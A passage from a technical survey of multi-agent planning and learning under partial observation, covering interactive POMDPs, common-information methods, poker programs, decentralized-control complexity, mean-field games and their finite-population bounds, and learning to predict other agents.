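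A second agent makes growls weaker evidence, because the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. Suppose the other agent has a 10 percent chance of opening each door in each round. If the first agent treats this only as noise, two growls from the left make it 95 percent sure the tiger is there. But it can also hear doors creak, with 90 percent accuracy. If it hears no creak with the second growl, it is 97 percent sure and should open the right-hand door. If it hears a creak from the left, it is just under 90 percent sure and should keep listening.

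An interactive POMDP also replaces the fixed 10 percent with a forecast from its model of the other agent. An agent that has heard nothing yet will listen, since opening a door at even odds has an expected payoff of −45. After hearing several growls from one side, it is likely to open a door, a change that constant noise cannot represent.

This approach does not require the agents to be in equilibrium, and an agent can use it to choose actions even when others behave unexpectedly. But its results depend on the chosen depth and on the assumptions about level-0 agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also accept that an agent may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply.

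It also requires a lot of computation. With M models at each level and a depth of l, the agent must solve on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) attributes this to three factors: the number of possible beliefs, the number of possible histories, and the nesting of beliefs, which makes the other two worse. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation due to the first factor by representing a belief as a random sample of states and models, with further samples for the beliefs inside each model, but this doesn't reduce the number of possible policies.

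### Planning from public information

The *common-information method* also avoids the regress, by planning only from what everyone knows. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed it for teams in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). They imagine a coordinator who sees the shared information but none of the private information. The coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of that agent's private information. The agent then takes the action that the rule assigns to its own information.

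Each of the two rescuers receives a private signal of "left" or "right", so each has four possible prescriptions: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. If both also hear a radio bulletin that names one of the two doors, each rescuer can be in four situations, one for each combination of signal and bulletin. Each then has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and the pair has 256 combinations of rules. A coordinator who has heard the bulletin needs to compare only the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for that bulletin. Doing this for both bulletins takes 32 comparisons instead of 256 and finds the same best plan.

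The coordinator finds the best plan for the whole team. A simpler procedure, in which agents take turns improving their own policies until none can improve the result by changing only its own, may stop at a worse plan. For example, in the version of the rescuers' problem with a penalty of 2, it could stop with both rescuers always going left. That plan earns an expected 0, while following their signals would earn 5.36.

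In *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) extend the method to agents with different goals.

1. Divide each agent's information into a common part, which all agents have, and a private part.
2. Replace each agent with a fictitious player who has the agent's goals but sees only the common information. Each fictitious player chooses a prescription for its agent.
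3. Compute the *public belief*, which is the probability distribution over the state of the world and everyone's private information, given the common information.
4. Start with the last round. For every possible public belief, find an equilibrium of the one-round game in which chance draws the state and the private information from that belief. Record each agent's expected payoff.
5. Move back one round, add the recorded future payoffs to the payoffs of that round, and solve again. Repeat until the first round.

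The fictitious players all have the same information, so each knows what the others believe and the regress does not arise. Any equilibrium between them is also an equilibrium between the real agents, because choosing a prescription for every public situation is equivalent to choosing an ordinary policy.

In a small example from the same paper, the hidden state is 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees it exactly, and agent 2 gets an observation that is wrong a third of the time. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the next state depends on the present one and on whether their choices match. After each round, the agents share everything they saw and did. From the second round on, the public belief can only give the new state a probability of 1/4, 1/2 or 2/5 of being 0. In a two-round game, the method finds an equilibrium in which each agent first picks the opposite of what it sees, then picks 1 in the second round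 whatever it sees.

### When the public belief depends on past policies

In that example, agent 1's first choice reveals the state exactly, but nobody needs to infer anything from it because the agents share their observations a moment later. The method of Nayyar and colleagues relies on this feature because it requires that the public belief not depend on the agents' past policies.

In general, the new public belief depends on the old one, the new public information and both agents' prescriptions. If agent 2 secretly changes its policy, agent 1 continues to update its belief using the policy it expects, so its belief becomes wrong. Agent 2 can compute both the correct belief and agent 1's mistaken one, and may do best by using both. The public belief then lacks some of the information agent 2 needs, so solving one round at a time for each public belief no longer works.

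The condition holds if agents share everything after one round, but it can fail with longer delays. It also holds if the agents' actions affect neither the hidden state nor the public information. It rules out inferences such as the one about the urgent agent on the server, where the meaning of "send" depended on the policy. A team does not need the condition, because its members can agree on their policies in advance and have no reason to depart from them, so each can work out the others' prescriptions.

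Ouyang and colleagues removed the condition for games in which all actions are public, only the agent itself sees its private state, and chance affects each private state independently. They look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of policies and a set of beliefs that meet two requirements. Each policy must be a best response given the beliefs, at every point in the game, and the beliefs must follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

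They still work backwards from the last round, but they treat the rule for updating the public belief as one of the unknowns. For each public belief, they solve for an update rule and a set of policies together. The policies must be an equilibrium of the round when everyone updates by that rule, and applying Bayes' rule to those policies must give back the same update rule. The circular dependence between beliefs and policies can then be resolved one round at a time.

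Secret deviations do less harm here than in the general case. If agent B on the radio channel secretly changes its policy, A's belief about B's buffer may become wrong. But B can see its own buffer, so it needs A's belief only to predict what A will do. B's belief about A's buffer stays correct, because it depends on A's policy and on actions that both agents saw. B therefore still needs to know only the public belief and its own state.

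If an agent takes an action that its assumed policy rules out, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. For example, this would happen if an observer assumed exact best response on the server and saw an agent send twice in a row on a perfect channel. Ouyang and colleagues allow any belief in such a case, as long as it gives no weight to states that could not have arisen under any policy. The logit response avoids the problem because it gives every action a positive probability.

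The other difficulty is that an equilibrium of this kind may not exist. The usual existence proofs need payoffs that change smoothly with beliefs, but here payoffs can jump when beliefs change slightly. For example, B's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability that its buffer is full reaches 2/3. Ouyang and colleagues proved existence only for games in which agents cannot influence the hidden states and no agent's private information affects its own payoff, though they conjectured that it holds more generally. In the equilibrium in their proof, agents ignore their private information, so an observer would learn nothing about it from their actions.

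The common-information method may miss some equilibria even when it succeeds. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) applies the method to systems that change linearly with normally distributed noise. Under certain conditions, the paper finds exactly one equilibrium of the type the method can compute, but it also gives an example of a game with other equilibria. An analyst who infers private states from one equilibrium may therefore be wrong about agents who are playing another.

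### Public beliefs in poker programs

Poker suits this approach because bets and table cards are public while each player's hand is private. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player starts with one of 1,326 two-card hands, and a public belief assigns a probability to each. When a player bets, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability of betting with that hand under the player's assumed policy.

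In 2017 the programs DeepStack and Libratus reached expert level in two-player, no-limit poker, and a program for more than two players followed in 2019. Kovařík and colleagues credit these advances to splitting the game by public information. Players need to consider only situations that fit the visible cards and bets, so a program can work on the current part of the game largely separately from the rest. In principle, it could split the game more finely using common knowledge, which is everything that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. But working out what is common knowledge can take a lot of computation, whereas information that everyone receives openly is easy to identify.

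Two-player poker is also an unusually easy case, because one player's gain is the other's loss. All its equilibria therefore have the same value, so it does not matter which one a program finds. An equilibrium policy also guarantees that value against any opponent, even if the program is wrong about the opponent's hand. The programs' victories show that their policies were good, but are weak evidence that their beliefs about a particular opponent's cards were accurate.

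### The cost of exact planning

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) compares the difficulty of three planning problems. Each problem is to decide whether some policy can earn at least a given total payoff over a fixed number of rounds. The number of rounds must be smaller than the number of states.

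| Who plans, and what they observe | Complexity class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete | Solvable in time that grows as a power of the problem's size |
| One agent with partial observation | PSPACE-complete | Solvable with a modest amount of memory, but probably not in a modest amount of time |
| A team of two or more with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Even writing down a solution can take exponentially long |

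Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the two single-agent results in 1987. Bernstein and colleagues added the result for teams.

A single agent's problem is easier because what the agent should do after one history does not depend on what it would have done after another. A computer can therefore check one history, erase its working and move on to the next. A team's histories can't be checked separately. A rescuer does not know which signals her partner has received, so her action must suit all of her partner's possible histories, and her partner's action after each of those must suit all of hers.

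The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles, where rules specify which types of tile may be neighbours. In the team version, chance picks two squares on the board and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same legal tiling. For instance, the agents must name the same tile if they have the same square, and compatible tiles if their squares are neighbours. The agents cannot talk to each other, so they are certain to avoid losing a point only if both have memorised the same legal tiling of the entire board. If they could talk, they would only have to find two tiles that fit. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, chance can pick the two squares with 40 yes-or-no choices, but each agent's policy has to specify a tile for each of more than a million squares.

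Therefore, no algorithm can solve every team problem in polynomial time. This is proven for teams, but only widely believed for a single agent with partial observation. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases for teams to take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their combined observations reveal the full state. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case, even for one agent with partial observation.

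The fictitious coordinator turns a team problem into a single-agent one, but this difficulty remains because the single agent must choose among what can be an enormous number of prescriptions. With 1,326 possible hands and two actions, there are 2¹³²⁶ prescriptions that assign a definite action to each hand. Garrido-Merchán also points out that a reduction can be exact but of little use to agents that are learning. A closely related reduction for teams requires the planner to know all the transition and observation probabilities in advance.

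These results cover the hardest cases. A problem with a helpful structure, like the game with only three possible public beliefs, can be far easier. For very large populations, most researchers replace the other agents with an average instead of tracking individual histories.

### Compressed memory

Agents can also save effort by remembering less. In *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Yang and Doan (2026) give each agent a finite set of internal states in place of its full history. One part of the internal state summarises the shared information and the other the agent's private memory. A fixed rule updates both parts after each round, for example by keeping only the last two observations. The agent's policy depends on its internal state and current observation.

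All agents then improve their policies at the same time. In each internal state, an agent increases the probability of actions that do better than its current average and decreases the probability of those that do worse. Yang and Doan measure progress by how much any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. They prove that the average of this gain over T updates is at most

C / √T + ε

Here C is a constant that depends on the game and on the policies produced during the updates. The first term halves when the number of updates quadruples. The second term, ε, comes from using a summary in place of the full shared history. It depends on d, the largest difference between the probabilities an agent would give to any event with the full history and with the summary. If the summary loses nothing relevant, d and ε are both zero. For small d, ε shrinks only with the square root of d, so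 making d 100 times smaller reduces ε by a factor of about ten.

The result applies to potential games, in which a single function changes by the same amount as any agent's payoff when that agent alone changes its policy. Teams are a special case, but many games with conflicting interests are not potential games. Yang and Doan also assume that the agents know exactly how good each action is, that the memory rule is fixed in advance, and that every internal state continues to occur under every policy. Their guarantee concerns equilibrium, which for a team can be much worse than the best joint plan.

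The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Take two agents with payoffs between 0 and 1 per round and a discount factor of 0.9, so that neither can earn more than 10 in total. Suppose every internal state accounts for at least a tenth of the agents' discounted time, and the agents always put at least half their probability on the best actions. If d is 0.01, the formula gives an ε of about 98, nearly ten times the most an agent could earn. To bring ε below 10, d would have to be about 0.0001.

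Short memories did much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. Yang and Doan tested pairs of agents on three small team tasks: a version of the tiger game, a shared radio channel, and a search for food on a four-by-four grid. Agents that remembered the last two rounds, including their partner's observations, earned more in the tiger and radio tasks than agents that used only their current observation. On the radio channel, the agents without memory did not learn to share. The experiments used neural networks and a related learning method, so they do not test the theorem directly.

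## Mathematical results on replacing a crowd by its average

If 100 agents use the shared server, they can choose "send" and "wait" in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. But the share that sends can take only 101 values, and it is all an agent needs to know about the others when deciding whether to send. Mean-field methods therefore track only how many agents are in each state or take each action, not which agents.

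The *empirical distribution* of N agents is the share of them in each state x:

μ(x) = (number of agents in state x) / N

The distribution can replace the individual agents if the game is *anonymous*, meaning that nobody's payoff or next state would change if two other agents swapped places. If the game depends on what agents do, as in the server example, the same definition applies to actions. As N grows, chance differences between agents tend to cancel out, and in the limit the distribution follows a predictable path μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on.

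### The two conditions of a mean-field equilibrium

A mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy π and a path μ that satisfy two conditions.

- **Optimality.** The policy π maximises the expected payoff of a single agent that takes the path μ as given.
- **Consistency.** If every agent follows π, the population's distribution follows μ.

In a game where agents see their own states, consistency means that for every round t and state x′,

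μₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ Σₐ μₜ(x) πₜ(a | x) T(x′ | x, a, μₜ)

The sum counts the agents that arrive in x′ from every other state. The transition probabilities T may depend on the population as well as on the agent's own state and action.

One agent among infinitely many cannot change μ, so the optimality condition is an ordinary single-agent problem. The two conditions are difficult to satisfy together because the best policy depends on the path, which itself depends on the policy.

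The population can change from round to round in an equilibrium of this kind. On the server with γ = 0, an urgent share that alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 meets both conditions, because sending only when urgent is optimal in every round and produces the alternation. A *stationary* equilibrium must also keep the population the same from round to round (μₜ₊₁ = μₜ). The server's only stationary equilibrium has an urgent share of 0.5.

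Economists have used models with a continuum of agents since the 1960s to describe markets in which no single trader can move the price. In *Anonymous Sequential Games* (1988), Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal gave each agent a state that changes over time and proved that equilibria exist. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines (2006) and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions (2007) then developed *mean-field games*, the first group from control engineering and the second from differential equations. In their continuous-time versions, one equation runs backwards from the end of the game to find the value of each state to an agent, and another runs forwards from the start to find the distribution of agents across states. In *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024), Laurière, Perrin and colleagues explain that the older models represent every member of the continuum, and that giving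 each member independent randomness takes some sophisticated mathematics. A mean-field game avoids this problem by following one representative agent and the distribution it faces.

A method with a similar name averages something different. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yaodong Yang and colleagues replace the actions of an agent's neighbours by their *mean action*. If agent j has Nⱼ neighbours, then

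āⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ aₖ, and Qⱼ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours and Q is the agent's estimate of its future payoff. The agent then picks its own action by a logit rule. There may be only a handful of neighbours, the agent still observes the state s, and āⱼ comes from what the neighbours have recently done rather than from an equilibrium calculation.

Yang and colleagues code each action as a list of zeros with a single 1, so the mean action is the share of neighbours taking each action. This loses nothing if each neighbour affects the payoff separately and the effects add up. Averaging raw numbers, however, can discard important information. For example, a driver going 30 miles an hour between one car going 20 and another going 40 matches their mean speed but is at risk of colliding with both.

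### The server with noisy agents

Under the logit response, the share that sends has to satisfy

m = u / (1 + e^(−λ(3 − 4m))) + (1 − u) / (1 + e^(−λ(1 − 4m)))

The first term counts urgent senders, and the second counts relaxed ones. Traffic m appears on both sides because agents respond to the traffic that their own choices create. Noisy response replaces the optimality condition here, and the consistency condition is unchanged. Starting from u = 0.7 with λ = 1, the population behaves as follows.

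| Round | Urgent share u | Share sending m | Share sending under exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.551 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.3 |

Close to the balanced point, the gap between u and 0.5 changes sign each round and shrinks by a constant factor. Let p be the probability that an urgent agent sends when m = 0.5, and q = 1 − p the probability that a relaxed agent does. The factor is

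k = (p − q) / (1 + 4λpq)

At λ = 1 this is 0.462 / 1.786, or about 0.26. The numerator is below 1 because some urgent agents wait and some relaxed agents send, so a surplus of urgent agents produces a smaller surplus of traffic. The denominator is above 1 because the extra traffic makes every agent slightly less likely to send.

The swings die out at every finite λ, from any starting point, because m always lies between u and 0.5 and the next urgent share is 1 − m. A small swing halves in about five rounds at λ = 5 but takes about 360 rounds at λ = 10. A population of very precise agents could therefore appear to be in a permanent cycle, even over a long period of observation.

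Noise also makes equilibria easier to compute. An obvious method is to guess the traffic, work out how agents would respond, use the resulting traffic as the next guess, and repeat. With u = 0.5 and exact best response, a first guess of 0.8 implies that nobody sends, so the next guess is 0, and the guesses then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With λ = 1, the first six guesses are 0.80, 0.28, 0.67, 0.37, 0.60 and 0.42, and the sequence converges to 0.5.

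Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) prove a general version of this in *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*. Their model penalises agents for policies that are too definite. One standard choice of penalty gives the logit response, with the penalty's weight α equal to 1/λ. Repeated guessing converges if α is large enough. In one of their tests they removed the penalty, so this guarantee no longer applied.

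The agents in that paper are also unsure how the population starts out, and they cannot observe it later. For example, people deciding whether to quarantine may have an incorrect report of zero infections. Jeloka and colleagues give these agents a cautious policy that puts extra weight on the starting points where they would do badly. They prove that this policy is still an approximate equilibrium, in their noisy and cautious sense, for a large finite population.

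In the paper's simulated epidemic, with four possible starting mixes of healthy and infected people, the cautious policy had an average return of −22.17. Policies that ignored the risk had average returns between −22.00 and −22.20, so caution lowered the return by less than one percent. The cautious policy also scored zero, the best possible score, on the paper's measure of exploitability. This is weak evidence for the policy, because the measure is how far a policy moves when the method updates it once more, and any policy on which the method has converged scores zero. The experiments used no human data, so they do not test whether people are noisy or cautious in this way.

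### How far a real crowd strays from its average

A finite population never matches its expected distribution exactly. Suppose exactly half of the server's agents are urgent and λ = 1. Each agent's choice has a variance of v = 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. If every pair of choices has correlation ρ, the variance of the share that sends is

Var(m) = v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

| Number of agents | Standard deviation of m, independent choices | Standard deviation of m, correlation 0.1 |
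|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.146 |
| 10,000 | 0.0044 | 0.140 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00044 | 0.140 |

If agents choose independently, having a hundred times as many makes their average ten times more accurate. But when their choices have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.14, and the average of a million agents is as hard to predict as that of ten independent ones.

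A small shared influence can produce this correlation. Suppose a news item shifts every agent's probability of sending by 14 percentage points in the same direction, up or down with equal chance. Any two agents' choices then have a correlation of about 0.1, even though each agent still makes its own random draw. Copies of one language model might be correlated in the same way. The program samples each copy's output independently, but the copies tend to misread the same things and often share much of their context. If the temperature is zero and the contexts are identical, their choices are perfectly correlated.

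Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, call such influences *common noise*, which can keep even an infinitely large population correlated. Mean-field theory can account for this by letting the path μ be random. An observer who has read the news item can again forecast traffic as accurately as in the independent case, at about 64 or 36 percent, but one who has not can do no better than 50 percent, give or take 14 points. The agents' forecasts also depend on what they know, so their best policies may now depend on the current state of the crowd as well as on their own.

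Fluctuations do not always matter to the agents. On the server, the cost of sending is 4m, so an agent can calculate its expected cost from the expected traffic alone. A cost of 8m² would also equal 2 at m = 0.5, but with a correlation of 0.1, fluctuations would raise the expected cost to 2.16. Busy rounds would raise the cost more than quiet rounds lowered it, so an agent that planned using only the average traffic would send too often.

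Carmona and Laurière also list *weak coupling* among the assumptions of the method, meaning that no single agent has much influence on the rest. An agent that sends a job raises everyone's cost by 0.0004 in a population of 10,000, but by 0.4 in a population of ten, where it should take this effect into account. A delivery company that controls a third of a town's vans is not weakly coupled to the traffic, however many other drivers there are.

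### Agents that see their own state imperfectly

Averaging also offers a way out of the endless beliefs about beliefs that make partially observed games so hard. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2017), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions*, study agents that get only a noisy reading of their own state. An agent's costs, its next state and the reading itself can all depend on the population's distribution. They remark that even with a small number of agents it is "all but impossible" to show that approximate equilibria exist. With a very large number it becomes manageable:

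1. Fix a path for the population's distribution.
2. A single agent that faces this path has a partially observable Markov decision process. Convert it into a problem in which the agent's belief about its own state plays the part of the state, and find the best policies.
3. Work out the path that the population would follow if everyone used such a policy.
4. Look for a path that reproduces itself.

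Saldi and colleagues prove that such a path exists. They also prove that if every agent in a finite population uses the corresponding policy, the most any agent can gain by changing its own policy approaches zero as the population grows. An agent in this equilibrium does not have to work out what others believe, because other agents' beliefs affect it only through the population's distribution, which it can calculate in advance.

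Suppose that in a single round on the server, half the agents are urgent, but each has only a signal about its own urgency that is right 80 percent of the time. A job is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 in expectation to an agent with an "urgent" signal, and 1.4 to one with a "relaxed" signal. At m = 0.5 the cost is 2, so the agents with an "urgent" signal send and the others don't. Half the population has an "urgent" signal, so traffic is the same as if every agent knew its own state. But one sender in five is relaxed, so a forecaster who assumed perfect self-knowledge would predict total traffic correctly while being wrong about a fifth of the agents.

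The theorem requires costs, transitions and readings to change gradually with the population's distribution, so it does not cover a server that crashes when more than half the agents send. It compares the equilibrium policy only with other policies that use the agent's own readings. It also gives no figure for how large the population has to be.

These agents remember all their readings. *Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (Zhang, Zhang and Yao, September 2026) extends the theory to agents that act on their current reading alone. Such agents are awkward to analyse because, in the paper's model, the population's distribution depends on the whole history of the readings, which no agent remembers. Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, under strong assumptions about how smoothly policies and distributions respond to changes.

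In their example, banks borrow from one another and all observe the same noisy signal of a hidden pressure on liquidity. Each bank incurs a penalty if its reserves end up far from a target. The researchers computed one equilibrium for banks with perfect recall and another for banks without it, then simulated each 8,000 times. The banks without recall estimated the hidden pressure almost as well, with a typical error of 1.140 compared with 1.131. But their average cost was 1.785, compared with −0.031 for the banks with perfect recall.

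The estimates are close, probably because the signal is a running total, so the latest reading already contains much of the information in earlier readings. But perfect recall also lets a bank work out how far average reserves have already moved and adjust its borrowing, which a bank that knows only the latest reading cannot do. The comparison uses one set of invented parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave for later work how well their equilibrium describes a finite number of agents.

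### Bounds for finite populations

An agent's *exploitability* is the most it could gain by deviating from the prescribed policy while the others follow it. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) calculate how exploitable agents are when N of them use a policy designed for an infinite population. In their games, agents see their own states, and payoffs and transition probabilities change continuously with the population's distribution. The result also depends on H, the number of rounds, and L, the most by which one round can magnify a difference between two population distributions when everyone follows the same policy.

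| Setting | Further assumption | Exploitability with N agents |
|---|---|---|
| H rounds | None | At most of order H²(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)/√N |
| H rounds, worst case | None | At least of order H, unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ |
| Endless game, stationary population | Differences never grow (L ≤ 1) | At most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N) |
| Endless game, stationary population, worst case | None | At least of order N to the power −log₂(1/γ) |

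The bound in the first row is the 1/√N error of independent sampling multiplied by a term for how errors build up. The starting distribution of N agents is off by about 1/√N, and each round can multiply the error by L and add some new error. Over 20 rounds, the sum 1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹ is about 2 if L = 0.5, 20 if L = 1, and about a million if L = 2. Because the error shrinks only as 1/√N, getting the same guarantee at L = 2 as at L = 1 takes about 2.7 billion times as many agents.

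An upper bound may be too pessimistic, so Yardim and colleagues built a game to show that this kind of growth can happen. Agents start on the left or the right with equal probability. The rules for moving favour whichever side has more agents, and they magnify a small majority about fivefold every two rounds. With infinitely many agents, the split starts and stays exactly even, and the only equilibrium policy is to choose between the two actions at random. With finitely many agents, one side will nearly always start with slightly more. In a population of a million, the initial imbalance is about a thousandth of the population, and it grows to the size of the whole population in about nine rounds. With a billion agents, this would take about thirteen rounds.

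After that, everyone is on the same side, but the mean-field policy is still designed for an even split, so it loses a roughly constant amount per round. Fixing this by making the population larger is impractical, because each extra round doubles the number of agents required. The finite game does have a simple, good solution that the mean-field calculation misses, a policy whose average exploitability per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

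In the endless game, the effect of adding agents depends on how much they care about the future. When L is at most 1, quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. Without that assumption, in the worst case, halving the lower bound on the error takes about 96 times as many agents at γ = 0.9 and more than 10²⁰ times as many at γ = 0.99.

These results concern the worst-case games. The lower bounds do not apply if an agent's transitions depend only on its own state and action, as they do on the server. If all agents there follow a fixed policy, an unexpected surplus of urgent agents cannot grow, because the next surplus is the present one multiplied by the difference between two probabilities. The average is least reliable when agents follow an emerging majority, as depositors do in a bank run. In such cases, a modeller should estimate L before relying on the average, even if N is large.

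### The difficulty of computing the equilibrium

Replacing the crowd by a distribution removes the number of agents from the calculation, but the calculation can still be hard. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding a mean-field equilibrium is, in general, PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium between two agents with many possible actions is another of these hardest problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

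The result holds even for games of two rounds in which transitions don't depend on the crowd and payoffs are linear in its distribution. The proof turns a two-agent game into a mean-field game. Half the population takes the first agent's role and half takes the second's. Everyone picks an action available to their role in the first round, then receives that action's average payoff against the choices of the other half in the second. In equilibrium, the shares of each half choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so a fast method for solving all mean-field games would also solve all two-agent games quickly. In this linear version, the required accuracy is part of the problem's input, so the result doesn't rule out a method that is fast at moderate accuracy.

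For stationary equilibria, the consistency condition is computationally hard even without any optimisation. When everyone's policy is fixed, finding a distribution that the policy leaves approximately unchanged is PPAD-complete.

Most practical algorithms assume more about the game. Some require that transitions do not depend on the crowd and that payoffs are *monotone*, which roughly means that agents do worse where the crowd is denser. Others require that differences between populations shrink over time, and they add a lot of noise to agents' choices. This noise makes the calculation converge, but it also moves the answer away from the equilibrium of fully rational agents. That is a defect if the aim is to find the best policy, but it may help in predicting people, provided that their errors resemble the noise.

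### Learning about agents from the path of the crowd

All these results start from a known game. An observer of a real population more often knows how the crowd moved and wants to work backwards to what its members are trying to do. The observer may have only totals, because records of individuals may be private.

Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, study what an observer can learn from such totals. They call two sets of parameters *consistent* if both produce the same probability distribution over the paths the observer can see, so the observer cannot distinguish them with any amount of such data. A family of games is *identifiable* if no two different sets of parameters in it are consistent.

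On the server, for example, an observer cannot learn λ from traffic while the population rests at u = 0.5, but can after a disturbance. Starting from u = 0.7, traffic in the first round is 0.55 if λ = 1 and 0.64 if λ = 5. With 10,000 independent agents, this difference is about twenty times the sampling error. To estimate λ this way, the observer must also be right that the agents follow a logit rule.

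An observer can sometimes work out agents' policies even if several sets of payoffs would explain them. Lambrecht and Laurière prove this for an observer who sees the distribution of both states and actions in every round, knows the transition rules and can reconstruct any common noise. If each game's equilibria all produce the same paths, all parameters consistent with the observations have the same equilibrium policies.

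Estimating the parameters by Bayes' rule would normally mean solving a new game for every candidate value. Lambrecht and Laurière avoid this by solving one larger game, in which the parameters are drawn at random at the start and revealed to every agent. The solution includes an equilibrium policy for every possible value. They simulate it many times, train a neural network to estimate how likely each path is under each set of parameters, and then apply Bayes' rule to the observed path.

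In their first test, agents choose where to sit on a beach with a bar, and random shocks push many of them at once. The observer had 100 recorded paths, with the distribution of positions at 5 of the 20 time steps and no record of actions. The method recovered the unknown payoff parameter accurately. It did better than an earlier method that also had the actions, although that method was not designed for common noise and Lambrecht and Laurière had to adapt it. A harder test had ten unknown parameters, nine for the appeal of different districts in a small city and one for how much agents dislike crowds. A single path was enough to recover the general pattern of which districts were attractive.

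The simulated agents in these tests were in a mean-field equilibrium of the assumed family, so the tests show that the method can find the right parameters when the model is true. The method would also return best-fitting parameters for a population that followed some other rule, and if both rules produced the same totals, a good fit to those totals would not reveal the mistake. Lambrecht and Laurière also ran the method on public data from the French electricity market, with producers as the agents and demand as the common noise. They describe that model as deliberately stylised and do not claim that it can predict the market.

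## Mathematical limits on predicting other agents

An outside observer can forecast traffic on the shared server without affecting the traffic, but an agent that uses the server acts on its forecast. Other agents may notice its actions and revise their own forecasts, and may then act differently than the first agent expected. Game theorists have asked since the early 1990s whether agents that reason well can learn to predict one another under these conditions.

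### Learning from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which agents can learn to predict each other. The agents play the same game over infinitely many rounds and see each other's actions. Each knows its own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. An agent starts with a belief about the policies the others might follow, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to it. The belief must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow. The agents' forecasts then become accurate along the path of play, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

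An example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect in every round. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round t, which may be infinite, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain that each agent's best response is always another policy of this kind, whatever probabilities it gives to the values of t. Each agent's actual policy is therefore one that the other considers possible, and the two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the agents also consider tit for tat, the policy of copying the other's last action, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

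The proof depends on the *merging* of beliefs with the truth. Let μ(h) be the actual probability that the other agent's policy produces its actions in history h, and let ξ(h) be the probability that the first agent's initial belief gave to them. If that belief gave weight w to the actual policy, then

ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h), so μ(h) / ξ(h) ≤ 1/w

for every history, however long. Each round multiplies the ratio by the actual probability of the latest action divided by its forecast probability. Wrong forecasts make the ratio grow on average, but it can never exceed 1/w, so the forecasts can't stay wrong. To put a number on this, let Dₜ be the *relative entropy* between the actual and forecast probabilities in round t, which is the expected logarithm of that round's factor. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Over infinitely many rounds,

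Σₜ E[Dₜ] ≤ ln(1/w)

An agent that gave its opponent's policy a weight of 0.001 therefore has a total expected error of at most 6.9. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.5 and the agent forecasts 0.9, D is 0.51, so on average the agent will make errors of this size fewer than 14 times. Its forecast will be off by at least 0.1 fewer than 350 times on average.

The bound limits how many errors the agents make but not when they make them. Before round 10,000, an opponent that plans to defect from that round on looks exactly like one that plans never to defect. The agents' forecasts are sure to become good and stay good eventually, but the agents may not know when this has happened. They also forecast only probabilities, so an agent that has learned that its opponent tosses a fair coin will still guess the next toss wrong half the time.

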